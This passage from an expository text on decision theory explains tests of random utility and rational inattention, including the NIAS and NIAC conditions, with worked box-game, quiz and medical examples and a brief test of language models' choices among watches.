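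One formulation, known as the half-space formulation, consists of the Block–Marschak inequalities. With 25 options there are about 419 million inequalities, far fewer than the number of rankings. If some menus are missing, the computer treats their choice probabilities as unknowns and looks for values that satisfy all the inequalities. The inequalities repeat a simple pattern, so the computer can solve the equations involved without storing the whole system.

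**The network-flow formulation** represents each ranking as a path that starts at the empty set and adds one option at a time, from worst to best, until it reaches the full set. A random utility model sends one unit of flow through this network, divided among the paths according to the probabilities of the rankings. The flow along the step that adds option a to complete the set A equals BM(a, A). In the café's record, the step that adds tea to coffee would need a flow of −0.1. To find the ranking that most improves the fit, a computer can search for the best path one layer of the network at a time. With 35 options, this takes about 7 seconds, compared with about 2,067 seconds for the earlier method.

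Chang and colleagues tried the new methods on pilot data from a study of choice overload, the tendency to fall back on a default option when there are too many alternatives. The data covered 25 options and 301 menus. The full test, with 10,000 resamples, took 25 minutes instead of 57 hours, partly because the new method ran on a graphics processor. It did not reject random utility (p = 0.139). They also extended the network method to budgets and tested 25 years of household spending together. That test took 49 seconds instead of 9.6 hours on an ordinary processor, and it did not reject random utility either (p = 0.501). Memory is now the main constraint. On a graphics card with 32 gigabytes, the network method can handle up to 35 options and the half-space method up to 24.

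Chang and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, choose Apple Watches from 8,807 menus, 2,000 times per menu. The test rejected random utility for both.

### When the menu changes what people know

The random utility model assumes that people know exactly how much they like each option when they choose, but it can accommodate some ignorance. Suppose a customer gets the same imperfect information about the drinks whatever is on the menu. Her estimates of their value then vary at random, and she chooses the drink with the highest estimate, so regularity still holds.

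But the proof of regularity assumes that her ranking of the drinks is the same for both menus, which fails if the menu affects what she learns. A new drink might give her a reason to learn more about the old ones, and she might then choose one of them more often, as people have done in at least one experiment. A record like the café's could therefore come from customers whose tastes never change and who make the best choice they can with what they know.

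## Why can the best choice under imperfect information look inconsistent?

Someone with fixed tastes who reads every price correctly and makes no mistakes when choosing can still seem inconsistent, because she doesn't know exactly what each option will give her. Her information may sometimes mislead her, or she may know more when choosing from one menu than from another.

### Misleading signals

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize of 10 and the other is empty. In state 1 the prize is in the left box, in state 2 it is in the right box, and the two states are equally likely. A player may open one box. Before she does, she gets a signal that points to the correct box 80 per cent of the time. Over 100 rounds she can expect this:

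| | Signal points left | Signal points right |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (prize on the left) | 40 | 10 |
| State 2 (prize on the right) | 10 | 40 |

The signal points left in 50 rounds, and the prize is on the left in 40 of those. If we treat the payoffs as utilities, opening the left box after a left signal is worth 8 on average, and opening the right box is worth 2. After a right signal, these values are reversed. She does best by following the signal every time, which earns her an average of 8 a round, compared with 5 if she ignored it.

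She still opens the empty box in 20 rounds. Suppose a tester later finds out where the prize was in each round and treats the contents of the boxes as her options. The tester sees her choose 10 over 0 in 80 rounds and 0 over 10 in the other 20. Unless she is indifferent to the prize, no utility function fits both choices. A tester who measured waste would conclude that she lost a fifth of the money on offer, although nobody with her signal could have earned more.

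### Does it help to redescribe the options?

One reply is that the tester misdescribed her options. After a left signal, she chose between an 80 per cent chance of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of 10, not between 10 and nothing, and she always took the better chance. If her preferences are over actions with uncertain payoffs rather than over outcomes, her choices contain no reversal.

Thoma defends this kind of move in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She argues that revealed preference theorists have to accept a "limited mentalism" and refer to the agent's beliefs when describing the options, but can still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour. On this view, Sam, who ate the wasabi, chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado cream.

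The tester usually can't see the player's signals, but this doesn't matter much if the player gets the same kind of signal whatever is on the menu. Suppose she can also take a sure payment of 6.

| Menu | Left box | Right box | Sure 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box, sure 6 | 50% | | 50% |
| Left box, right box, sure 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

From the smaller menu, she opens the left box after a left signal, since 8 is more than 6, and takes the sure 6 after a right signal. When the tester adds the right box, she opens it after a right signal instead of taking the 6, and she opens the left box exactly as often as before. Her choices therefore satisfy regularity.

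Lu (2015), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, develops the general theory of such choosers. They have one utility function, but hidden signals change their beliefs, and the probability of each belief is the same for every menu. Lu shows that this is a random utility model, and that choices between pairs of actions suffice to identify the utility function (up to its scale) and the information. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, note that regularity also holds in signal detection theory, a standard model of perception in psychology, because people receive a fixed kind of noisy signal and act on it optimally.

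All this depends on the player having the same information whichever menu she faces. If she got her signal only when all three options were available, she would take the sure 6 from the smaller menu, because without a signal the left box is worth only 5. Adding the right box would then lead her to choose the left box half the time instead of never.

What a person learns can change when the payoffs change, even if the source of information stays the same. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay give an example with two equally likely states and two actions, here called d and e.

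| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d | −2 | 4 |
| e, at first | 0 | −2 |
| e, after an improvement | 0 | 0 |

The person sees a reading of e's payoff that may be off by up to 1 in either direction. At first, e's two possible payoffs are far enough apart that she can work out the state from the reading, so she takes e in state 1 and d in state 2. After the improvement, e's payoff is 0 in both states, so she can no longer learn the state from the reading. She then always takes d, which has an average payoff of 1. Improving e has therefore made her go from choosing it half the time to never choosing it. She makes the best use of her information in both cases, but a tester who ignored the change in her information would think that she disliked improvements.

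### Learning that depends on the menu

So far we have taken the information as given, but people can often choose how much to gather, and its value depends on what they can do with it. Economists call someone rationally inattentive if she chooses her information to maximise her expected payoff minus its cost.

The payoffs in this example come from Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*. The two states are again equally likely.

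| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| b | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| c | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the agent can learn the state for certain at a cost of 3. When the menu contains only a and b, learning the state would let her take a in state 1 and b in state 2, for an average of 24, or 21 after the cost. That is less than the 23 she gets by taking a straight away, so she takes a without learning the state.

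When c is added, a is still her best choice if she doesn't learn the state, at 23. If she learns the state, she can take c in state 1 and b in state 2, for an average of 32.5, or 29.5 after the cost. So she learns the state and takes b in state 2.

Adding c takes her from never choosing b in state 2 to always choosing it, even though c pays nothing in that state and she never takes it there. It affects her choice in state 2 only by making the state worth learning. A tester who couldn't see the state would still notice something odd, since b goes from never chosen to chosen half the time. Any cost of learning between 1 and 9.5 gives the same result, because learning adds 1 to her average payoff on the smaller menu and 9.5 on the larger one.

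The idea comes from Matějka and McKay, though Dean also credits Ergin. In their version, the decision maker can buy any information she likes, at a cost proportional to how much she expects it to reduce her uncertainty. She first chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and an action that pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If state 1 is likely enough, she learns nothing and always takes the sure payoff. A third option pays a large amount Y in state 1 and loses Y in state 2. Once it is available, she has to learn something about the state, and when state 2 looks likely, she takes the action she used to ignore. Because her information is imperfect, she sometimes takes that action in state 1 too, so she becomes more likely to choose it in both states. Matějka and McKay conclude that a random utility model can't always describe a rationally inattentive person.

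Caplin and Dean offered laboratory subjects menus built in the same way, and adding the third option did make them choose b more often in state 2.

Redescribing the options doesn't solve this problem. Before the agent learns anything, a is a sure 23 and b is an even chance of 20 or 25. She chooses a when these are the only two options, but chooses b half the time when a third is added. The tester could instead describe b as the agent sees it after learning that the state is 2, when it is a sure 25. That removes the reversal, but b is then a different option on each menu, so the tester can no longer check one choice against the other. A tester who can redescribe the options for every menu can never find a contradiction.

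The agent does have stable preferences over complete plans, each of which says whether to learn and what to do afterwards.

| Plan | Average payoff after costs | Needs c on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Take a without learning | 23 | No |
| Take b without learning | 22.5 | No |
| Learn, then take a in state 1 and b in state 2 | 21 | No |
| Learn, then take c in state 1 and b in state 2 | 29.5 | Yes |

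The decision maker picks the best available plan both before and after c is added. Adding c doesn't change how she ranks the old plans, but it gives her a new one that includes b. Her choices of plan are consistent, but they can look inconsistent to the tester, who sees only her final action and not the learning that came before it.

*Hidden Information Acquisition and Static Choice* (Van Zandt, 1994) shows that any rule for choosing from menus, however erratic, is consistent with well-behaved choices in a larger problem that includes hidden and costly learning. If the tester sees only which option people pick from each menu, and puts no limits on what they might have learned or what it cost, no pattern of choices can show that they are not maximising utility.

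### When any belief will do

Even if a tester fixes the payoffs and leaves only the beliefs free, nearly every record of choices passes. A record passes if, for each choice, some belief would make the chosen action optimal.

In the two-box example, let q be the probability the player assigns to the prize being on the left. The left box is then worth 10q to her and the right box 10(1 − q). Opening the left box is optimal if q is at least 1/2, and opening the right box is optimal if q is at most 1/2. Some belief therefore makes each choice optimal, so any sequence of choices passes the test. Even someone who opened the empty box in all of a hundred trials would pass, because the tester could suppose that she was sure each time that it held the prize.

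The same is true of a, b and c. On the full menu, c is optimal if she thinks the chance of state 2 is below 42.5 per cent, a if she thinks it is between 42.5 and 60 per cent, and b if she thinks it is above 60 per cent, so each choice is optimal under some belief.

Such a test can rule out only dominated actions. An action is dominated if another action, or a random mixture of other actions, has a higher payoff in every state. That alternative then has a higher expected payoff under any belief, so under each belief at least one other action is better than the dominated one. Game theorists have also proved that, with finitely many actions and states, every action that is not dominated is optimal under some belief.

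With the two boxes, a sure payment of 4 is dominated, because tossing a coin to pick a box gives an expected 5 in either state. A sure payment of 6 is not dominated, and it is the player's best choice if she thinks the prize has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being on the left.

*Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) contains an example with more options, in which the "state" is what the other player does.

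| Action | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 0 |
| m | 3 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 2 |

No belief justifies m or d. For example, playing u 60 per cent of the time and c 40 per cent gives an average payoff of 3.4 or 1.2, depending on what the other player does, which is more than m gives in either case. A test that allows any beliefs would therefore reject someone who played m or d, but it would accept any sequence of u and c. Allowing any decision rule as well would make the test even weaker. Galeazzi and Marti point out that d becomes a possible choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do and wants the best worst-case payoff, since both c and d guarantee her at least 1.

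Utility maximisation can't be tested if the tester can choose both the utility function and the prior. As Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) note in *Revealed Information*, the tester can then always make the person indifferent between all the actions she takes. Similarly, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value can explain any purchases a shopper makes.

A tester who assumes that people are fully informed will therefore call some sensible people irrational, but if the tester allows any belief, almost everybody will pass. Caplin and Martin warn that without some restriction on perception, rational choice theory becomes vacuous, because "some distorted perception of reality" can explain any behaviour. They assume that people, like the doctor with her test, know how reliable their signals are. To check whether a record fits that assumption, the tester has to compare people's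 choices with what was actually true.

### Recording the state as well as the choice

State-dependent choice data are the observed probabilities of choosing each action in each state. In the box game, the tester would record how often a player opens the left box when the prize is on the left and how often when it is on the right. The four players below all open the left box half the time overall.

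| Player | Opens left in state 1 | Opens left in state 2 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the prize is | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Follows the 80 per cent signal | 80% | 20% | 8 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Usually picks the wrong box | 20% | 80% | 2 |

A tester who saw only how often each person opened each box couldn't tell them apart, but one who also recorded the state, meaning which box held the prize, could. The first three could all be making the best use of what they know, even though one of them knows nothing. The fourth can't be, because when she opens a box, the prize is in the other one 80 per cent of the time, and she would earn 8 on average instead of 2 if she always switched. This calculation uses only the chance of each state given the action she took, which economists call her revealed posterior.

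The state also helps the tester to learn what people want. Suppose the prizes are a mug and a pen, with the mug on the left in state 1 and on the right in state 2. A player opens the left box 80 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 per cent of the time in state 2. Whichever box she opens, it contains the mug 80 per cent of the time, and the other box contains it only 20 per cent of the time. If she understands her signals, her choices are optimal only if

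0.8 U(mug) + 0.2 U(pen) ≥ 0.2 U(mug) + 0.8 U(pen),

which means that she likes the mug at least as much as the pen. Caplin and Martin work through a case with these numbers. She takes the pen home a fifth of the time, but the tester doesn't have to treat this as evidence that she sometimes prefers pens. If the tester could assume any belief, she might just as well be a lover of pens who keeps misreading her signals.

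In the example with a, b and c, the tester would see that the agent's choices don't depend on the state when she has the smaller menu but depend entirely on it when she has the larger one, which is evidence that she learned more when c was available. The tester can then ask whether learning was worth more to her on the larger menu, as it was here, instead of treating the change as a contradiction.

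According to Caplin and Dean, psychologists have long used data of this kind, and such data are standard in statistical studies of choice, but economists only recently began using them for revealed preference tests. The data are easiest to collect in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the state and can repeat the same problem many times. Outside the laboratory, researchers need a state that they can observe but the chooser may miss. Caplin and Dean mention a study of shoppers by Chetty and co-authors, in which the state is whether the posted price includes sales tax.

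Often nobody has such records. Doval and colleagues give the example of a judge who decides whether to grant bail. A researcher can count how often the judge grants bail, but the state is whether the defendant would reoffend if released, and nobody finds that out for a defendant who stays in jail.

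## Did the agent make the best use of what it had learned?

A tester with state-dependent choice data still can't see what signals a person received. Caplin and Martin worked out what the data must look like if the person understood her signals, whatever they were, and acted on them as well as she could. Their test, published in its final form in 2015, compares what she earned from an action with what she would have earned by taking a different action every time she chose that one.

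### The revealed posterior and the NIAS condition

Let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and P(a|ω) the probability that she takes action a in that state. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state ω given that she took a is

r_a(ω) = μ(ω) P(a|ω) / Σ_ν μ(ν) P(a|ν),

where the sum covers every state ν. This is the revealed posterior of a. The top of the fraction is how often she takes a in state ω, and the bottom is how often she takes a at all.

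Caplin and Martin's condition is called no improving action switches, or NIAS. Every action she takes must be optimal at its revealed posterior. If U(a, ω) is the utility of action a in state ω, this means that

Σ_ω r_a(ω) U(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω r_a(ω) U(b, ω)

for every action a that she takes and every action b that she could have taken. Multiplying both sides by the probability that she takes a gives a form that is easier to work with:

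Σ_ω μ(ω) P(a|ω) [U(a, ω) − U(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

The left side is what she would lose per round, on average, if she replaced a with b every time.

### One signal, two priors

In the two-box game, suppose the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the prize is worth 10, and the player always opens the box the signal points to. The table shows what happens over 100 rounds, first if the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and then if it is on the left 80 per cent of the time.

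| Prior for left | She opens | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Chance that her box has the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Left | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |
| 50% | Right | 15 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 80% | Left | 56 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 80% | Right | 24 | 14 | 0.37 |

When the boxes are equally likely, she earns 350 from the 50 rounds in which she opens the left box, and would have earned 150 by opening the right box instead. The same is true with left and right swapped, so NIAS holds.

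With the 80 per cent prior, she opens the right box in 38 rounds and finds the prize in 14 of them. She earns 140 in those rounds but would have earned 240 by opening the left box, so NIAS fails. Following the signal earns her 7 a round, while always opening the left box would earn 8. Even when the signal points to the right box, the prize is in the left one 63 per cent of the time. She should follow a signal like this only if it is correct at least 80 per cent of the time.

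Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. She acts as if the two boxes were equally likely to hold the prize and ignores how common each state is. We can't prove from the record that she made this mistake, because she would make the same choices if she knew the prior but thought the signal was right 85 per cent of the time. Either way, she has misjudged where the prize is likely to be, given the signal.

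Caplin and Martin derive the condition for any player facing the 80 per cent prior. If she opens the left box with probability p when the prize is on the left and q when it is on the right, she passes only if

p ≥ 0.75 + 0.25q.

Our player has p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, so the right side is 0.825 and she fails. A lopsided prior makes the test much more demanding. With equally likely boxes, the condition is just p ≥ q, and half of all records would pass if p and q were drawn at random between 0 and 1. With the 80 per cent prior, only one in eight would pass.

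An agent can fail NIAS even if each of her actions is right more often than it is wrong. In an example from Dean, two states are equally likely. Action a pays 20 in state 1, action b pays 10 in state 2, and each pays nothing in the other state. The agent chooses a with probability 1/2 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2, and otherwise chooses b. When she chooses b, the chance of state 2 is 4/7, so b is probably the right action. But she would do better on average by choosing a, which would be worth 8.6 rather than 5.7, because its prize is twice as large.

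A record can also pass even though it looks like a reversal of preference. With the mug and the pen again, and the mug equally likely to be in either box, one of Caplin and Martin's examples amounts to a player who opens the left box 90 per cent of the time when it holds the mug and 70 per cent of the time when it holds the pen. She seems to prefer mugs in the first state and pens in the second. But when she opens the left box, it holds the mug 56 per cent of the time, and when she opens the right box, it holds the mug 75 per cent of the time, so someone who likes mugs and has a poor signal could choose this way.

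### Why the tester doesn't need the actual signals

The revealed posterior may be a belief that the player never held. Suppose the two boxes are equally likely, and her signal is right 60 per cent of the time in half the rounds and 80 per cent of the time in the other half. She knows which kind of signal she is getting and always follows it. The tester calculates a revealed posterior of 70 per cent, although the player was always either 60 or 80 per cent sure. This doesn't invalidate the test, because an action that is optimal at both beliefs is also optimal at their average.

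The general proof that an optimal agent satisfies NIAS uses the same idea:

1. Suppose she takes action a after any of K signals, which give her posteriors γ_1, ..., γ_K. Let w_k be the share of her a-choices that follow signal k.
2. The revealed posterior is the average of these posteriors, r_a = Σ_k w_k γ_k.
3. Since a is optimal after each signal, Σ_ω γ_k(ω) [U(a, ω) − U(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every k and every available b.
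4. Multiply each of these inequalities by its w_k and add them up. The result is Σ_ω r_a(ω) [U(a, ω) − U(b, ω)] ≥ 0, which is NIAS.

The proof makes no assumption about where the signals came from or whether she chose them sensibly.

NIAS is also sufficient, because the tester can construct signals that explain any record satisfying it. The tester invents one signal for each action the agent takes, and lets the signal for a arrive in state ω with probability P(a|ω). By Bayes' rule, the agent's posterior after that signal is r_a, and NIAS guarantees that a is optimal there. An agent who received these signals and took the matching actions would therefore choose optimally and produce the same record.

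The invented signals may be cruder than the real ones. In the example with two kinds of signal, the tester's version only points left or right, without showing whether it was a 60 or an 80 per cent signal. Caplin and Dean prove that the real information structure is always at least as informative as the invented one, in the sense that adding noise to the real one can produce the invented one. By David Blackwell's theorem, the real information is therefore worth at least as much to her in any decision problem. So the tester recovers a lower limit on what she knew.

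### Advice worth following

Game theorists arrived at the same inequalities by studying advice. Suppose an adviser can base a recommendation on the true state, and the decision maker hears only the recommendation. She will follow it if no other action would be better given what she learns from it about the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, call this condition obedience. For a single decision maker with no other information, it is the NIAS inequality with "the adviser recommends a" in place of "she takes a".

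In their example, a firm can invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing earns 0.55 if the project is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so without advice the firm would not invest. A government that wants as much investment as possible can recommend it every time the project is good and 55 per cent of the time when it is bad. A firm that hears this recommendation thinks the project has about a 65 per cent chance of being good. Its expected profit from investing is then exactly zero, so it is willing to invest. A firm that invests in every good project and 55 per cent of the bad ones therefore just satisfies NIAS. If it invested in 60 per cent of the bad ones, it would fail.

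*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) calls a rule for recommending actions a Bayes correlated equilibrium if everyone is willing to follow its recommendations. For a single decision maker with a given prior and utility function, these rules are exactly the records that satisfy NIAS. Bergemann and Morris start with a game and ask which outcomes some information could produce, while Caplin and Martin start with an outcome and ask whether some information could have produced it. Both rely on relabelling each signal with the action it leads to. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends the argument to people who take a series of actions and may learn more between them.

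### When the tester doesn't know the payoffs

If the tester knows the prior but not the utilities, each μ(ω)P(a|ω) is a known number. The NIAS inequalities are then linear in the unknown utilities, so the tester can look for a solution by linear programming, as with the Afriat inequalities. With M actions there are at most M(M − 1) inequalities, one for each possible switch from one action to another.

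Giving every prize the same utility would satisfy all of these inequalities, so Caplin and Martin require at least one to be strict. The tester can impose this by requiring the left sides to add up to at least 1. This choice of scale is harmless, like the one for the λs in the Afriat inequalities.

Take the player who follows her 70 per cent signal despite the 80 per cent prior, but put a mug in the box that held the prize and a pen in the other. Let d = U(mug) − U(pen). The two inequalities are

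(0.56 − 0.06)d ≥ 0 and (0.14 − 0.24)d ≥ 0.

The first requires her to like the mug at least as much as the pen, and the second requires the opposite. Both hold only if she is indifferent, which the strictness requirement rules out, so she fails the test no matter which prize she prefers. But when the boxes are equally likely, nearly every record passes if the tester doesn't know which prize she prefers. The tester can suppose that she prefers the mug if she finds it more than half the time, and that she prefers the pen otherwise.

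The test can detect a mistake here because the same two prizes turn up in both boxes. If the prize could be worth 20 to her on the right but only 10 on the left, following the signal would be sensible even with the 80 per cent prior. Her 38 choices of the right box would then earn 280, while choosing the left box on those occasions would earn 240.

A tester who lets utility vary freely with both the action and the state can explain almost anything. As long as the actions she takes all have different revealed posteriors, the tester can set

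U(a, ω) = 2r_a(ω) − Σ_ν r_a(ν)²,

and each of these actions is then the best of them at its own revealed posterior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets up a linear programme with this much freedom, but adds inequalities for the cost of information. If the prior is unknown too, the NIAS inequalities contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

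### What NIAS cannot detect

An agent who learns very little can satisfy NIAS. Caplin and Martin describe someone choosing from a list of four items worth $1, $2, $3 and $4, in random order. She reads only the top item, takes it if it is worth $3 or $4, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. She earns about $3.17 on average, whereas reading the whole list would earn her $4 every time. She still passes because switching all her choices of one position on the list to another position would not raise her average earnings. A player who always opens the left box also passes if the prize is there at least half the time.

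An agent who learns the wrong things can also satisfy NIAS. For example, a doctor whose patients may have a trivial infection, a dangerous one or both might test only for the trivial one. If each treatment she gives is the best available given that test result, she satisfies NIAS, however many dangerous infections she misses.

Averaging can also hide bad decisions. Suppose the boxes in the box game are equally likely to contain the prize. In half the rounds, the player knows where the prize is and takes it. In the other half, she gets a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time and does the opposite of what it indicates. She finds the prize in 70 per cent of the rounds overall, so her record is identical to that of someone who follows a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. She passes the test, although she would have found the prize 80 per cent of the time if she had followed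 all her signals.

Passing NIAS guarantees that she did at least as well as she would have by taking any one action every time. This follows from adding up the NIAS inequalities for switching to that action over all the actions she took. With only two actions, this guarantee is equivalent to NIAS, because replacing one of them with the other means always taking the other.

With three or more actions, NIAS requires more than doing at least as well as always taking the same action. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. A player always finds it when it is in the first box, but when it is in the second or third, she opens the wrong one of those two 60 per cent of the time. She finds the prize in 60 per cent of all rounds, compared with one-third if she always opened the same box. But she fails NIAS, because she would do better by opening the third box whenever she opens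 the second.

The test can be stricter if the tester knows some of what the agent saw. Suppose the firm in Bergemann and Morris's example has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and may also have other information. A firm that never invests satisfies NIAS, but their formula implies that a firm making good use of this signal must invest in at least 44 per cent of the good projects.

The tester usually doesn't know what the agent saw, but can compare the agent's choices across decision problems. In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, people looked at 100 balls on a screen and guessed whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct guess earned a 5 per cent chance of a cash prize in some rounds and a 40 per cent chance in others. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, calculate that the guesses, pooled across participants, satisfied NIAS at both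 rewards. People were right 67 per cent of the time for the smaller reward and 71 per cent for the larger one. If the limits on their perception were fixed, they could have been right 71 per cent of the time for the smaller reward too. NIAS doesn't detect this shortfall because it checks each decision problem separately. But if counting balls takes effort, it may have been sensible to look less carefully for the smaller reward.

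## Was the information worth what it cost?

Looking less carefully when there is less to win makes sense only if careful looking costs something, in money, time or effort. A tester rarely knows that cost, but Caplin and Dean found a test that doesn't require it. The tester compares what a person learned in several decision problems and checks whether any cost could make all those choices of information optimal.

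### The model

A decision problem is a set of available actions, each with a known payoff in every state. In Caplin and Dean's model, the agent deals with it in three steps:

1. She chooses an information structure π, which fixes the probability of each signal in each state.
2. She receives a signal and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. She takes the action with the highest expected utility at her posterior.

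The gross payoff G(A, π) is what she can expect to earn in decision problem A with information structure π, before she pays for the information. If signal k arrives with probability q_k and leaves her with posterior γ_k, then

G(A, π) = Σ_k q_k × [the highest value of Σ_ω γ_k(ω) U(a, ω) among the actions a in A].

The value of information depends on the actions available. For the doctor deciding whether to treat an infection, G was 8.96 with the test and 8 without it. If she had run out of the drug, G would have been 8 either way, because the result could not have affected what she did.

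K(π) is the cost of the information structure π, measured in utility. The agent chooses π to maximise G(A, π) − K(π). Caplin and Dean let K be almost any function, so the model covers shoppers who incur a small cost for each price they look up. K can also be infinite for information the agent can't get, which lets the model cover people with a fixed capacity for processing information. But K can't depend on which actions are available or on their payoffs. For example, a medical test must cost the same whatever the doctor can do with the result.

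The tester knows the prior, the utilities and the state-dependent choice data for each decision problem, but doesn't know K and can't see the signals. The tester therefore replaces the real information structure with the one invented for the NIAS test, which has one signal for each action the decision maker takes. This is called the revealed information structure.

### Better information where it was worth less

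Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states and three actions.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 20 |
| c | 0 | 10 |

The agent takes the better action two-thirds of the time in each state when she chooses between a and b, and three-quarters of the time when she chooses between a and c. This looks odd because a mistake in state 2 lowers her payoff by 20 on the first menu and by only 10 on the second.

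To see whether a cost of information could explain her choices, we can calculate what each information structure is worth on each menu. The revealed structure from {a, b} leaves her two-thirds sure of state 1 half the time and two-thirds sure of state 2 the other half. On {a, b}, she then earns 2/3 × 10 on average when she takes a and 2/3 × 20 when she takes b, or 10 overall. The revealed structure from {a, c} leaves her three-quarters sure each time. On {a, b}, it would have earned her an average of 7.5 after one signal and 15 after the other, or 11.25 overall. The same calculation for {a, c} completes the table.

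| Menu | Information she had on {a, b} | Information she had on {a, c} |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 10 | 11.25 |
| {a, c} | 6.67 | 7.5 |

With her information, she earned 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 over the two menus. If she had instead used the better information on {a, b} and the worse on {a, c}, she would have earned 11.25 + 6.67, or about 17.92.

No cost function can account for this, because the swap wouldn't change her total spending on information. On {a, b}, the better information was worth an extra 1.25 and she did without it, so it must have cost at least 1.25 more than the other. On {a, c}, it was worth an extra 0.83 and she got it, so it can have cost at most 0.83 more.

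The decision maker satisfies NIAS on both menus, so testing each menu separately would reveal nothing wrong. She only just satisfies it on {a, b}, because when she takes a, b would have been worth exactly as much. She could therefore have earned the same 10 by learning nothing and always taking b.

### What if her real information was better?

These calculations use the revealed information structures, which may be less informative than the player's real ones. In the two-box game, for example, the player who got 60 and 80 per cent signals equally often revealed only a 70 per cent signal. With a prize of 10, she would average 7 a round with either information structure. If the tester adds the option of a sure payment of 6.5, she would turn it down with the 70 per cent signal and average 7. With her real signals, she would take the 6.5 when her signal was weak and open a box when it was strong,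 for an average of 7.25.

By Blackwell's theorem, the real information is worth at least as much as the revealed information in every decision problem, because someone with the better signal could always add noise to it herself and then act as she would have acted on the worse one. (The theorem also gives the converse, that a structure worth at least as much in every decision problem must be more informative.)

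In the problem where the tester observed her choices, her real and revealed information have the same gross payoff, because both lead to the same actions in the same states. So if we use her real information in the example, the total she earned is still 17.5 and, by the theorem, the total after the swap is still at least 17.92, which means the tester is right to reject regardless of her real information.

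### Cycles of more than two problems

Comparing decision problems two at a time can miss a contradiction, as the weak axiom did with the apples, bread and cheese. Suppose there are three true-or-false questions, one each on history, geography and science, and a student takes three quizzes that each contain two of them. Each statement is equally likely to be true or false. In every quiz, she looks up one answer and guesses the other. The last three columns show her expected points after looking up each answer.

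| Quiz | Points for a correct answer | She looks up | History | Geography | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History 4, geography 6 | History | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | Geography 4, science 6 | Geography | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Science 4, history 6 | Science | 8 | 5 | 7 |

She always looks up the answer that is worth less. That might make sense in quiz 1 if the geography answer takes longer to find. If she swapped her information between any two quizzes, her total for the two would fall from 14 to 13, so no pair of quizzes contradicts the model. But if she had looked up geography in quiz 1, science in quiz 2 and history in quiz 3, she would have scored 24 instead of 21 with the same three searches. For her choices to be optimal, geography would have to cost at least 1 more than history, science at least 1 more than geography, and history at least 1 more than science.

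Caplin and Dean's condition, no improving attention cycles or NIAC, rules out contradictions of any length. Take any decision problems A_1, ..., A_J from the record, and let R_1, ..., R_J be their revealed information structures. NIAC requires that

G(A_1, R_1) + G(A_2, R_2) + ... + G(A_J, R_J) ≥ G(A_1, R_2) + G(A_2, R_3) + ... + G(A_J, R_1).

The left side is what she earned from her information in the problems where she used it. The right side is what she would have earned if she had used the next problem's information in each problem, and the first problem's information in the last.

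Mathematicians call a condition of this form cyclical monotonicity. In the simplest case, one number describes each problem, such as the size of a prize, and one number describes each information structure, such as the chance of guessing correctly. The total is then highest when larger prizes go with higher accuracy, so cyclical monotonicity only requires that accuracy never fall as the prize rises, and checking pairs is enough. The quizzes require the longer cycle because no single lookup is best for all of them. Revealed preference tests for shoppers have the same form if an extra unit of money is always worth the same to the shopper, and *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that NIAC is equivalent to a test of this kind.

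### Why NIAS and NIAC are enough

Caplin and Dean prove that a record is consistent with their model for some cost function if and only if it satisfies both NIAS and NIAC. The theorem applies to any finite number of decision problems.

We already know that anyone who acts optimally on her signals satisfies NIAS. If she also chooses her information optimally, she satisfies NIAC too, which we prove in three steps. Let π_j be her real information structure in problem A_j, and let problem 1 follow problem J.

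1. In each problem, her own information was at least as good as the next problem's, after costs: G(A_j, π_j) − K(π_j) ≥ G(A_j, π_{j+1}) − K(π_{j+1}).
2. Add up these inequalities around the cycle. Each cost appears once on each side, so all the costs cancel. What remains is that the sum of G(A_j, π_j) is at least the sum of G(A_j, π_{j+1}).
3. Replace the real structures with the revealed ones. The left side stays the same, and by Blackwell's theorem the right side can't rise. The result is NIAC.

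The other direction is harder, because the tester has to find a cost function that explains the record. Caplin and Dean treat this as an assignment problem in their proof, like deciding which factory should go on which site. Here the decision problems are the factories and the revealed information structures are the sites. Pairing problem j with structure l produces G(A_j, R_l).

Any way of reassigning the structures breaks up into separate cycles, so NIAC implies that no reassignment can raise the total. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that the best assignment always comes with a set of shadow prices. If the owner of each factory had to pay these prices for a site, each would want the site that the best assignment gives them. For information, this means that there are prices k_1, ..., k_J such that

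G(A_j, R_j) − k_j ≥ G(A_j, R_l) − k_l

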